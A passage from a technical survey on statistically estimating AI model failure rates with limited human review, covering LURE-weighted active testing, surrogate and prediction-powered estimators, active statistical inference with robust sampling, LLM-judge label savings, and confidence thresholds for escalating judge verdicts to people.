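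A better surrogate makes this bias worse, because more of the sampled outputs are then failures. Kossen and colleagues saw the same bias when they sampled images according to a classifier's own uncertainty and averaged the losses without weights. The unweighted average clearly overestimated the classifier's error.

### The levelled unbiased risk estimator

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator would remove the bias, but it needs each output's overall inclusion probability, which is hard to calculate when the chances change after every draw. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived an estimator that needs only the chance of each draw at the moment it happens. They called it the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE:

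$$\hat\theta_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,\ell_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{1}{r_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}, \qquad r_m = (N-m+1)\,q_m(i_m).$$

Here $N$ is the pool size, $M$ is the number of labels, $i_m$ is the output selected on draw $m$, and $q_m(i_m)$ is the probability of selecting it on that draw.

Just before draw $m$, $N-m+1$ outputs are left, so a uniform draw would give each a chance of $1/(N-m+1)$. The ratio $r_m$ is the output's actual chance divided by this uniform chance, and $1/r_m$ is the usual inverse-probability weight. A plain average gives each output a weight of 1, so $1/r_m - 1$ is the difference between the two weights. The fraction $(N-M)/(N-m)$ shrinks this difference on early draws and leaves it unchanged on the last one.

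The fraction comes from the way Farquhar and colleagues built the estimator. Each draw gives an unbiased estimate of the pool's average loss by itself. Add up the losses on the outputs already labeled, use the new output to estimate the total for everything that was still unlabeled, and divide by $N$:

$$a_m = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{t<m}\ell_{i_t} + \frac{\ell_{i_m}}{q_m(i_m)}\right).$$

A simple average of the $M$ estimates is also unbiased, but it counts early outputs too heavily because they appear again in every later estimate. With 100 uniform draws from a pool of 1,000, the first output would get a weight of 1.099 and the last 0.901, although they should count equally. LURE weights the later estimates more heavily, so that the average weight of an output is 1 at every position in the sampling order. Under uniform sampling, every weight is exactly 1, and LURE reduces to the plain average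 over the sampled outputs.

With a pool of 1,000 outputs and a budget of 100 labels, for example, a uniform first draw would give each output a chance of 0.001. If the surrogate predicts that an output is safe and gives it a tenth of that chance, the term in parentheses is $10 - 1 = 9$, the fraction is $900/999$, and the weight is about 9.1. An output with ten times the uniform chance on the first draw gets a weight of about 0.19. On the hundredth draw, an output with a tenth of the uniform chance gets a weight of 10.

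LURE is unbiased only if every remaining output has some chance of being picked on every draw. Otherwise its estimate is too low, like one from flagged outputs alone. Both the language-model and image experiments therefore set a minimum chance. Kossen and colleagues raised any chance below a fifth of the uniform chance to that level, and Berrada and colleagues used a tenth. The weight of 9.1 is about the largest an output can get on the first draw with a floor of a tenth.

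### The best chance for a yes-or-no failure

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In the pool of 10,000, LURE with 400 labels has a standard error of about 1.03 percentage points, hardly better than the 1.07 from a simple random sample, even though the surrogate has each group's failure rate exactly right.

The explanation is that a failure is a yes-or-no event that the surrogate can only partly predict. Ignore for a moment that sampling removes outputs from the pool. If output $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, the variance of a single weighted draw depends on

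$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Setting $q_i = p_i/\sum_j p_j$ makes this equal to the failure rate, as uniform sampling does. Reviewers find more failures among the high-risk outputs, but the few they find among the low-risk ones have such large weights that the gain disappears. The small improvement in the example comes only from not drawing the same output twice.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) recommends predicting each output's average squared loss and sampling in proportion to its square root, because variance depends on the square of the loss. A loss of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the average squared loss is the probability of failure, $p_i$, and the best sampling probability is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. In the example, this makes a flagged output about 4.5 times as likely to be sampled as a passed one, instead of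 20 times. The standard error falls to 0.84 points, close to the 0.82 that ideal quotas give with two strata.

Real surrogates are not perfectly calibrated, and some do better than this calculation suggests. Kossen and colleagues needed fewer labels to estimate an image classifier's accuracy when they sampled in proportion to the predicted probability of error, without taking the square root. A surrogate that makes less extreme predictions, or a high floor on the chance of selection, brings the selection chances closer together, much as the square root does.

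### When the surrogate rates a failure as safe

Suppose a pool of 1,000 outputs contains ten failures, so the true failure rate is 1%. Suppose also that the surrogate rates all ten as so safe that each is only a tenth as likely to be drawn as it would be under uniform sampling. Each draw then has about a 0.1% chance of picking a failure, and about 90% of samples of 100 contain no failures and give an estimate of zero. In the remaining samples, a single failure adds at least 9.1 percentage points to the estimate. The estimates still average 1% across runs, but no single estimate is close to that. A simple random sample of 100 would miss all ten failures only about 35% of the time, and each failure it found would add one percentage point.

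The problem doesn't show in the sample. If the sample contains no failures, every weighted loss is zero, and so is a standard error calculated from them. After 100 random reviews that find no failures, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3%. For outputs sampled at a tenth of the uniform rate, the corresponding limit is nearly 30%.

Kossen and colleagues found many mistakes of this kind when they sampled by a classifier's own uncertainty. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the classifier was sometimes confident and wrong, so its uncertainty underestimated some losses by orders of magnitude. An ensemble of separately trained networks avoided most of these errors. In another test, they trained a neural network on only 250 pictures of clothing. Sampling by the network's own uncertainty was worse than uniform sampling, and the best surrogate was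 a random forest, a much simpler model. The forest seems to have helped because it made different mistakes from the network. A developer should therefore be wary of using a language model, or a close relative of it, to choose which of the model's outputs people check.

### Letting the surrogate fill in the missing labels

Another way to avoid large weights is to stop weighting the labels altogether. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, use each human label to improve the surrogate, then average the surrogate's predicted losses over the whole pool:

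$$\hat\theta_{\text{ASE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_i)}\big[\ell(f(x_i),y)\big].$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the tested model's answer to input $x_i$, and $\pi$ is the surrogate's probability for each possible label. This method interpolates, using the surrogate to estimate the losses that nobody measured. One label can change the surrogate's predictions for many similar items, and the developer can pick the most informative items instead of drawing them at random. In the 2022 experiments on image classifiers, this method needed fewer labels than LURE.

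However, errors in the surrogate carry over to the estimate. If the surrogate gives the passed outputs in the running example a failure probability of 0.01% instead of 2%, the estimate leaves out 183 of their 184 failures. New labels help only if they correct the surrogate, and a surrogate that is too simple for the task may stay wrong however many labels it is trained on. With the same surrogate, LURE can have a large variance, but it is still correct on average.

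Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that, on a table of metabolic pathway data, interpolation with a linear surrogate had a median squared error almost 80 times that of uniform sampling after 500 labels. Replacing the linear model with a random forest made interpolation better than uniform sampling on that dataset, but a random forest made it substantially worse on CIFAR-10, a simpler set of photographs in ten categories. A developer would have to know in advance whether a given surrogate would help or hurt on their data.

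### Fixed surrogates for large language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes little compute for a small classifier but a lot for a language model. Berrada and colleagues instead use a language model with 50 labeled examples in its prompt as the surrogate and never update it, so it processes each item in the pool only once. They use LURE because interpolation with a fixed surrogate would give the same estimate however many labels people added.

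Their main experiments tested the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on four classification tasks: sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in financial news, hate speech, and whether a sentence is subjective. They estimated logarithmic loss, which is large when the tested model gives the correct label a low probability. Even a correct answer has some loss, so the results concern average loss, not a failure rate.

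Across tasks, tested models, surrogates and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median squared error was 32% lower than with uniform sampling. Small models could guide the testing of much larger ones. On financial news with 100 labels, a 7-billion-parameter surrogate reduced the error for the 70-billion-parameter model by 38%, compared with 51% when the larger model was its own surrogate. Berrada and colleagues also got good results when they chose items by the surrogate's uncertainty alone. The tested model then only has to answer the items that people label, which saves a lot of compute if the pool is large.

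Despite the good median result, active testing sometimes did worse than uniform sampling. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter surrogate answered only 42% of questions correctly. When it was used to choose test questions for the 70-billion-parameter model with examples in its prompt, the estimation error after 400 labels was 30% higher than with uniform sampling. The error was 40% higher when the larger model was its own surrogate. Berrada and colleagues call such failures graceful because the estimates still improve with more labels, but a team would have done better to sample uniformly. On hate speech, where only 11% of sentences belong to the rarer class, no surrogate changed the estimation error for the same 70-billion-parameter model by more than 5% after 400 labels.

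The worst failure was on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. With the 70-billion-parameter model as its own surrogate, the error after 400 labels was 3.4 times that of uniform sampling. The surrogate and the tested model had the same examples in their prompts, so their predictions could never differ. For 45 of the 10,000 reviews, the model gave the recorded label a probability below about 0.7%. Berrada and colleagues checked these 45 labels and found that 75% were wrong. The model had probably classified many of these reviews correctly, but the wrong labels gave them very high losses. Because the surrogate predicted very low losses for them, few were sampled, and those few had large weights.

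Removing 136 high-loss reviews from the pool solved the problem. Of these, 67% had wrong labels, but on the other 45 or so the model was confident and wrong. The filter therefore removed real mistakes too, and a real mistake that the surrogate misses harms the estimate as much as a labeling error does. The filter also needs labels for the entire pool, which an ordinary test doesn't have. On the same task, the 7-billion-parameter surrogate had slightly less error than uniform sampling, so a more accurate surrogate does not always give a better estimate.

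Berrada and colleagues also tried to tell developers how far off a single estimate might be. They resampled the weighted losses many times with replacement (the bootstrap) and used the spread of the resulting averages to estimate LURE's mean squared error. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean squared error 88% of the time, and about 94% of the time in most runs once there were at least 100 labels. The intervals describe the size of the error, not the loss or failure rate itself. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues note that they also lack a theoretical guarantee, because resampling ignores the dependence between draws. Resampling the reviewed outputs also cannot reproduce a kind of failure that the reviewers never saw.

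### Answers longer than one word

The Llama experiments used one-word labels, for which a model's probabilities are easy to read. For longer answers, it is less clear which uncertainty to measure. In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by turning each multiple-choice question into a true-or-false statement built from the answer the model ranked second. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on two medical datasets and one science dataset. Sampling in proportion to the model's raw uncertainty about the statement gave an average error 88% higher than random sampling did. On questions about medical research papers, the error was 4.5 times as high.

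Another score, which compares the model's probabilities with an even split between true and false, cut the average error by about 40% relative to random sampling. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues say that it gives less weight to answers in which the model is deceptively confident. But their formula, $-\tfrac12\log p - \tfrac12\log(1-p)$, gives confident answers more weight. A statement the model rates 99% likely to be true scores 3.3 times as high as one it rates 50% likely. If the experiments used the formula as written, the gain probably came from checking more confident answers, where a missed mistake does the most harm.

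Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, let the models write free-form answers. They tried LURE with two measures of a surrogate's uncertainty. One averages the uncertainty over the tokens of an answer, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. This measure can be high just because there are many ways to phrase the same answer. The other, semantic entropy, groups several answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread across the groups. If $p_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$, semantic entropy is

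$$-\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

It is zero when all the answers agree, and about 0.61 when seven out of ten give one answer and three give another.

Neither version of LURE beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks with 100 labels. Since the better measure of uncertainty did not help, Zeli Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the weights, which magnify every case where the surrogate is sure and the tested model is wrong. Semantic entropy seems especially prone to this problem because it is exactly zero whenever the surrogate keeps giving the same answer to a question. The experiment doesn't rule out that LURE could beat uniform sampling with a less extreme sampling rule, such as one based on the square root of a predicted failure probability.

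Their replacement returns to stratified sampling. A small surrogate writes ten answers to each question. Questions with zero semantic entropy form one stratum, and the rest go into four strata of equal size. The labeling quota for stratum $h$, which contains $N_h$ questions, is

$$m_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right),$$

where $p_h$ is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root stands in for the unknown standard deviation in Neyman's formula. Reviewers label a random sample from each stratum, and the estimate is the usual stratified mean.

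The method is safe largely because of the 0.75 offset. The square root is at most 0.5, so the term in parentheses stays between 0.75 and 1.25. Apart from rounding, no question is more than about 1.7 times as likely to go to a reviewer as any other. With this offset, the AttributedQA bin that confidence-based quotas cut from 25 labels to 5 would have kept at least 15.

At 70 labels, the method lowered MSE by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. The table shows how many labels each approach needed for the same precision. The average saving was 22.9%.

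| Benchmark | Surrogate and tested model | Uniform sampling | Stratified method | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | Qwen-3.5 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | Qwen-3.5 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | Qwen-3-VL 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

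Some of the gain comes from the strata and some from the quotas. In a separate test on MMLU-Redux, averaged over five budgets, proportional quotas reduced MSE to 91.4% of its level under uniform sampling, and the new quotas reduced it to 83.7%. Ideal quotas, calculated from all the labels, reached 82.8%. Results at individual budgets are noisier. With 100 labels, the new quotas appeared to beat the ideal ones, reaching 80.7% compared with 85.7%, which must be mostly chance.

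These savings are smaller than the best results with LURE, but a surrogate's mistakes also distort the estimate much less. In the pool of 1,000 with 100 labels, a failure that the surrogate rates as safe would add at most about 1.7 points to the estimate, instead of 9.1. However, the limit on sampling rates that reduces this error also reduces the method's benefit when failures are rare. The best rates can then differ between strata by a factor of 20 or more, and a rule that keeps them within a factor of 1.7 finds few more failures than a random sample. All four benchmarks also have answers that a program can extract and compare with a key, so the results don't show how well the method would work on open-ended conversations.

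### Correcting the losses before weighting them

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues keep LURE's weights but apply them to smaller numbers. Their method, prediction-powered active testing, adds a proxy, a model that predicts a label for every item in the pool. Scoring the tested model against those predicted labels gives a proxy loss $\tilde\ell_i$ for each item, with average $\tilde R$ over the pool. The estimate is

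$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPAT}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\left\{\ell_{i_m} - \lambda\left(\tilde\ell_{i_m} - \tilde R\right)\right\}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives LURE. Any $\lambda$ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, as in prediction-powered inference. If the proxy predicts losses well, the expression in braces varies much less from item to item than the loss does, so the weights magnify less variation.

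The method also changes the sampling rule to favor items where the surrogate predicts a large gap between the true loss and the proxy's correction, because sampling a high-loss item helps little if the proxy already accounts for that loss. In the experiments, the corrected estimator worked better with this rule than with LURE's original rule or random draws. Even with random draws, it beat both uncorrected random sampling and LURE, so part of the improvement comes from prediction-powered inference rather than active selection.

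The tests covered image classification and regression on tables of data, such as hourly bicycle rentals, but not language-model outputs. On CIFAR-10 with 500 labels, the new method's median squared error was roughly 8 to 13 times lower than with random sampling, depending on $\lambda$, while LURE's was almost twice as high as with random sampling. The new method's nominal 90% intervals contained the true average loss in 89% to 90% of runs, compared with 68% for LURE and 83% for random sampling. On one of the metabolic-pathway datasets, the new method's intervals did so in 88% to 90% of runs.

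Good coverage on these tasks doesn't guarantee good coverage for rare failures. If the surrogate and the proxy both treat a failing output as safe, the true loss is 1 and the proxy loss is 0, so the corrected loss is $1 + \lambda\tilde R$, slightly larger than the uncorrected loss. The output still has a small chance of review and a large weight if selected, so the proxy doesn't reduce its effect on the estimate.

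## Sampling in proportion to expected judge error

Prediction-powered active testing draws outputs one at a time, so each draw changes the chances for the next. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) proposes a simpler scheme that also combines selective sampling with a correction. Each output has its own chance of human review, and a separate random draw determines whether it is reviewed. The chance is higher where the judge is likely to be far from the human label, but never zero.

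### The estimator and the best chances of review

The estimate is the judge's average score over the pool plus the weighted correction from prediction-powered inference, so it is unbiased for any judge. The new part is the choice of each output's inclusion probability $\pi_i$. For a fixed pool, with $y_i$ as the human label and $s_i$ as the judge's score, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - s_i)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\right).$$

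An output adds a lot to the sampling variance of the failure-rate estimate when the judge's error on it is large and its chance of review is small. If the judge scored the output exactly right, it adds nothing, whatever its chance of review.

The argument behind Neyman's quotas, applied to single outputs, then gives the best rule:

$$\pi_i \propto \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(y_i - s_i)^2 \mid x_i\right]},$$

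where $x_i$ is everything the team knows about the output before review. The judge's error takes the place of the spread of the human labels. Suppose the judge in the pool of 10,000 gave every flagged output a score of 0.4 and every passed one 0.02, which are the true failure rates. With 400 labels, the rule would send an average of 93 flagged and 307 passed outputs to reviewers, the same split as Neyman's quotas, and the standard error would again be 0.82 points.

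The team has to estimate the expected error. When the labels are numbers, such as incomes, Zrnic and Candès train a second model on past data to predict the size of the first model's errors. When the labels are yes or no, they use the first model's confidence. If that model assigns output $i$ a probability $p_i$ of failure, the uncertainty is $2\min(p_i,\,1-p_i)$, and the output's chance of review is proportional to this uncertainty.

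As in active testing, making review chances proportional to the failure probability, rather than to its square root, is too extreme when failures are rare. In the example, it makes a flagged output 20 times as likely to be reviewed as a passed one, while the best ratio is 3.5. The ratio of 20 gives a standard error of 1.08 points, worse than the 0.95 from the same correction with equal chances, even though the judge's probabilities are exactly right.

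### Mixing with uniform sampling

Zrnic and Candès guard against bad uncertainty scores by blending the selective rule with a uniform one. For an average of $n$ labels,

$$\pi_i^{(\tau)} = (1-\tau)\,\pi_i + \tau\,\frac{n}{N}.$$

If they have historical labels, they choose $\tau$ to minimize the estimated variance on those labels. Otherwise, they often set it to 0.5. With $\tau = 0.5$, every output has at least half the chance of being sampled that it would have under uniform sampling, so the variance is at most about twice that of uniform sampling. The table shows the effect in the example, using the same accurate judge scores throughout.

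| How the chance of review is set | Flagged outputs reviewed, on average | Passed outputs reviewed, on average | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all outputs | 32 | 368 | 0.95 |
| Proportional to the judge's uncertainty | 254 | 146 | 1.08 |
| Half uncertainty, half uniform | 143 | 257 | 0.85 |
| Proportional to the square root of uncertainty | 112 | 288 | 0.82 |
| Best possible rule | 93 | 307 | 0.82 |

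The uniform half recovers most of the possible gain here, even though nothing was wrong with the judge's scores. It also limits how much any one output can change the estimate. This lets Zrnic and Candès build confidence intervals that hold at any sample size, without assuming that the estimate follows a bell curve. These intervals are wider than the usual ones.

### The original experiments

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on three fully labeled datasets, hiding the labels and revealing only those the method selected. They compared it with estimates from a random sample of labels without predictions, and with prediction-powered inference, which uses the same predictions but gives every item an equal chance of being labeled.

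The first dataset was a Pew Research Center survey from after the 2020 US election. A model predicted from people's backgrounds whether they approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. To reach the same interval width, active inference needed over 85% fewer responses than random sampling without predictions, but only about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference. If random sampling alone needed 100 responses, adding predictions cut the number to about 20 and also choosing whom to ask cut it to about 15, so most of the saving came from the predictions. Results were similar for Donald Trump's messaging and for a study of protein structure, where selection saved 20–25% of the labels.

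Selection helped far more in the third test, where it saved over 60% of the labels compared with uniform sampling. This test used US census data to estimate the slope of a regression line relating income to age. The method favored people whose incomes were hard to predict and who also had a strong effect on the slope. Favoring cases with a stronger effect on the estimate can't save labels when measuring a failure rate, because every output counts equally toward the rate.

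Selection based on a weak model can do worse than uniform sampling. When Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten people, active inference needed roughly 17% more responses than uniform sampling with the same model, even with a $\tau$ of 0.5. When they retrained the model after every 100 responses, active inference needed 30–35% fewer. The estimate stays unbiased during retraining as long as each prediction and each chance of review depends only on earlier labels.

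### One confident miss

None of these experiments involved rare failures, where the main danger is a failure that the judge scores as almost certainly fine. Take a pool of 2,200 outputs and a budget of 200 labels. One output has a judge score of 0.02 and an inclusion probability of 0.01. It happens to be selected, and the reviewer finds that it is a failure. Its correction adds

$$\frac{1}{2{,}200}\times\frac{1-0.02}{0.01} \approx 0.045$$

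to the estimated failure rate, or about 4.5 percentage points. With equal chances of review, the same failure would add about 0.5 points.

The weight is correct because the reviewed output represents about 100 others with the same chance of review. As in active testing, if such failures are few, most samples will miss them all and give an estimate that is too low, with no sign of the error. Deleting the surprising result, or capping its weight after seeing it, would leave only those low estimates and bring back the bias the weights are meant to remove.

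Reweighting the same labels afterward can't make the estimate more precise. The team can draw a new random sample of low-scoring outputs, but it is better to set a higher minimum chance of selection before sampling starts. With $\tau = 0.5$ and 200 labels, no missed failure can add more than 1 percentage point to the estimate.

A selective method can also look safe because its test case contains no failures that the judge confidently missed. The 2,200 outputs and 200 labels come from glide-py's *Uncertainty scores available*, a tutorial for GLIDE, a software library for this kind of estimation. Its simulated judge reports a hallucination rate of about 5% when the true rate is 10%. But the tutorial gives the sampler the judge's exact expected error for every output, and these errors are so similar that each output's chance of review is between 0.079 and 0.101. A failure the judge missed could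 therefore add at most about 0.6 percentage points to the estimate. The method estimated a rate of 8.8%, with a 95% interval from 5.2% to 12.3%. A real judge's confidence could vary much more and be much less accurate.

### Robust sampling

A fixed $\tau$ of 0.5 wastes labels if the uncertainty scores are good and may be too low if they are bad. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use the data to decide how far to move toward uniform sampling. Their preferred version raises the original chances to a power and rescales them to fit the budget:

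$$\pi_i^{(\rho)} \propto \pi_i^{\,1-\rho}.$$

Setting $\rho = 0$ leaves the chances unchanged, and $\rho = 1$ makes them equal. At $\rho = 0.5$, a ratio of 20 between two outputs' chances shrinks to about 4.5. This setting gives the square-root rule in the table, which is close to optimal for rare yes-or-no failures.

The team first labels a "burn-in" sample and uses it to fit a model of the judge's squared error, $\hat e_i^2$. It could then choose the $\rho$ that minimizes the predicted variance, which depends on $\sum_i \hat e_i^2/\pi_i^{(\rho)}$. But if the team also used $\hat e_i$ to set the original chances, this search always returns $\rho = 0$, because the error model is checking its own advice. Li and colleagues therefore minimize the worst result over a range of possible mistakes in the error model. If the mistakes can have a combined size of up to $c$, measured as the square root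 of the sum of their squares, the quantity to minimize becomes

$$\sum_i \frac{\hat e_i^2}{\pi_i^{(\rho)}} \;+\; c\,\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{1}{\big(\pi_i^{(\rho)}\big)^2}}.$$

The second term penalizes low review probabilities, even where the model predicts no error. A larger $c$ moves the rule closer to uniform sampling, and Li and colleagues choose $c$ by cross-validation.

They prove that, without the penalty, the method has no more variance than either uniform sampling or the original selective rule. This holds only in the limit of large samples and if the estimated $\rho$ approaches the best one. The evidence for smaller samples and the penalty comes from experiments. In three of these, GPT-4o labeled texts for political leaning, politeness and misinformation, and stated its confidence in each label. Sampling according to that confidence often gave wide intervals because the model was overconfident.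 The robust version was essentially never worse than uniform sampling or the original rule, and sometimes much better than both.

Rare failures are a harder test than these, because a small burn-in sample, like a small pilot, will often contain no confident misses. The error model and the cross-validation would then have no direct evidence that the judge makes this mistake. Li and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen $c$ can leave the rule too close to uniform sampling or too far from it. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) still describe active inference as "brittle when uncertainty estimates are noisy" and learn a smoother sampling rule instead.

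### Comparison with a stratified sample

Active methods should be compared with simpler designs that use the same judge scores, not only with uniform sampling. Liu and colleagues tested both active methods on the 19 question-answering systems in AttributedQA, with a nominal budget of 250 labels each. The robust method had a lower MSE than a uniform control with the same pilot labels and correction for 18 systems, so selection clearly helped within that procedure. But it beat the proportional stratified mean, which needs no pilot and no error model, for only four systems. The standard method, in GLIDE's version with a cap on the number of labels, beat the proportional stratified mean for seven.

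One likely reason is that the stratified mean only requires scores that sort outputs into groups with different failure rates, while the active methods also require information about where the judge's errors are large. Independent draws can also leave some score ranges with too few labels by chance, which fixed quotas prevent.

The case for the active methods therefore depends on much better information about the judge's errors than its score alone provides. The replay doesn't settle whether the methods would do better when failures are rare.

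### Expected and hard label budgets

The number of reviews varies when outputs are drawn independently. A rule that gives 2,200 outputs an average chance of one in 11 selects 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 13. The GLIDE tutorial used 183 labels instead of the planned 200. In the replay, the robust method exceeded its nominal 250 labels in about 48% of runs. Liu and colleagues checked whether this variation explained the results by comparing each run with a stratified sample of the same actual size. The counts stayed at four and seven systems.

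The difference matters if the team has money or reviewers for only 200 labels. Stopping after the 200th review would give outputs late in the queue a lower chance of review than their weights assume. If the queue is chronological, the estimate would underweight a new kind of failure that appeared on the last day. One solution is to plan for fewer labels on average. With an average of 173, for example, fewer than one run in 50 would exceed 200. Liu and colleagues recommend fixed quotas, or a method designed for a hard limit.

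### How many labels a judge can save

If the judge isn't accurate enough, even the best correction can't save many human labels. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, using human labels to correct its verdicts can at most halve the number of labels needed. This limit often applies to the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

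The judge's own errors limit how much it can reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and gets 5% wrong. The judge answers the same questions, also gets 5% wrong, and flags every answer that differs from its own. In the best case, the two never make the same mistake. The judge then catches every failure but also flags an equal number of correct answers, so only half its flags are right. Its verdicts explain 47% of the variation in the human labels, so when every answer has the same chance of review, they can reduce the number of labels needed by at most 47%. If half of the model's mistakes are also the judge's mistakes, the judge misses half the failures and the maximum reduction drops to 22%.

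Selective sampling can save more labels in this example, but it relies on knowing where the judge goes wrong. In the best case, all the uncertainty is in the 10% of answers that the judge flags. A team that knew this could review only those answers and would need one nineteenth as many labels as without a judge. If the judge shared half of the model's mistakes, the same plan would miss half the failures, and the team couldn't tell from the labels it collected. The best quotas for that second case would save 34% of labels, compared with 22% from giving every answer an equal chance of review.

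### Planning the sample size

Kim and Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, give equivalent formulas for planning a study with equal chances of review. If people label $n$ of $N$ outputs, and $r^2$ is the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels, then the labels are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - r^2\left(1 - n/N\right)}$$

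labels without a judge. The 65 labels that do the work of 200 in Kim's example depend on an $r^2$ of 0.7. If a small pilot had overestimated $r^2$ and the true value were 0.4, they would be worth only 106. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value or checking a range of plausible ones.

Having a weak judge grade more outputs makes little difference. With a judge whose $r^2$ is 0.1, doubling the number of judged outputs from 200 to 400 reduces the number of human labels needed from 95 to 92, if the goal is to match the precision of 100 human labels alone. With an $r^2$ of 0.8, it reduces the number from 33 to 25.

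Arawjo's software package, evalstats, provides rules of thumb based on simulations. A judge is worth using if $r^2$ is at least 0.4, because the human labels are then as informative as about 1.5 times as many labels without the judge. If $r^2$ is below 0.2, Arawjo recommends discarding the judge's scores or improving the judge. Each system or condition should have at least 30 human labels, and the package reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15.

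These minimums are too low for rare failures. The judge in the running example has an $r^2$ of about 0.22, barely above the level at which Arawjo would abandon it. At the example's 5% failure rate, a random sample of 30 labels will contain no failures about one time in five, and the correlation then can't be calculated. A small sample can also show perfect agreement between judge and reviewers, and the correction then treats the judge as flawless. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labeled set for each condition, one false alarm and one miss, and disclosing them. This widens the interval without changing the estimate of the judge's bias.

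### What selective sampling assumes

Arawjo's guidance requires the team to choose the labeled outputs completely at random. The team can sample selectively instead if it records each output's chance of review, but then the planning formula no longer applies. The formula uses one correlation for the whole pool, which doesn't show whether the judge's errors occur among outputs with a high or low chance of review. The team needs to know how large the errors are at each level of confidence, including among the outputs the judge confidently passes, which the team plans to review least.

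A sample selected to estimate one quantity is also less useful for estimating others. Zrnic and Candès show that the best probability of review for each output depends on the quantity being estimated. If a team chooses outputs according to the judge's uncertainty about dangerous medical advice, the same labels may give a very imprecise estimate of how often the model invents sources. The weights keep that second estimate unbiased, but most of the invented sources may be in outputs that had little chance of review.

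## Accepting confident verdicts and escalating uncertain ones

A simpler rule than weighted random review is to accept the judge's verdict whenever its confidence is above a threshold and escalate the rest to humans. Humans then never review outputs above the threshold, so the estimated failure rate depends on the mistakes the judge makes when it is confident.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) showed how to set the threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate. The judges compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A verdict is correct if it matches the human choice, or the majority choice when several people voted.

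### Confidence from simulated annotators

Language models tend to be overconfident when they judge which of two outputs is better. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, the probability GPT-4 assigned to its chosen answer differed from its rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Asking GPT-4 to state its confidence in words worked no better.

Jung and colleagues instead ask the judge to imitate several people. They take $K$ labeled comparisons from each of $N$ annotators, show the judge one annotator's examples at a time, and ask which response that person would prefer. The confidence is the highest average probability:

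$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x,\ \text{examples from annotator } j).$$

If five simulated annotators give response A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.7, the judge averages them and picks A with a confidence of 0.75. On AlpacaEval, this method cut the average gap between confidence and agreement to 9.5 points, but the gap was only 11.3 points when the examples had random labels. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from averaging over several prompts, and only a little from imitating real people.

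### Setting the threshold with human labels

The team first collects human labels for a random calibration set, usually 500 comparisons in these experiments. For each candidate threshold $\lambda$, it counts the $n_\lambda$ calibration items with confidence of at least $\lambda$ and the $k_\lambda$ of those on which judge and human disagree. It then calculates the highest true disagreement rate that is still reasonably consistent with that count:

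$$\hat R^{+}(\lambda) = \sup\left\{R : P\big(\text{Bin}(n_\lambda, R) \le k_\lambda\big) \ge \delta\right\}.$$

The threshold passes if this upper bound is no higher than the tolerated disagreement rate, $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1 and 200 items above the threshold, it passes with 14 disagreements but fails with 15, even though 15 is only 7.5%. The margin below 10% allows for the possibility that the calibration sample has unusually few disagreements by chance.

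The team starts at the highest threshold, works down, and stops at the first failure. The last threshold that passed becomes $\hat\lambda$. This fixed order matters because a team that tried many thresholds and kept any that passed would give luck many chances. The result is a guarantee that, for at least a share $1-\delta$ of calibration sets,

$$P\big(\text{judge agrees with human} \mid c(x) \ge \hat\lambda\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

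Jung and colleagues compared this with choosing the lowest threshold at which the observed disagreement rate is below $\alpha$. With GPT-4 as the judge, choosing the threshold that way met the target in only 47.5% of runs on one dataset and 54.4% on another.

### Stronger models before people

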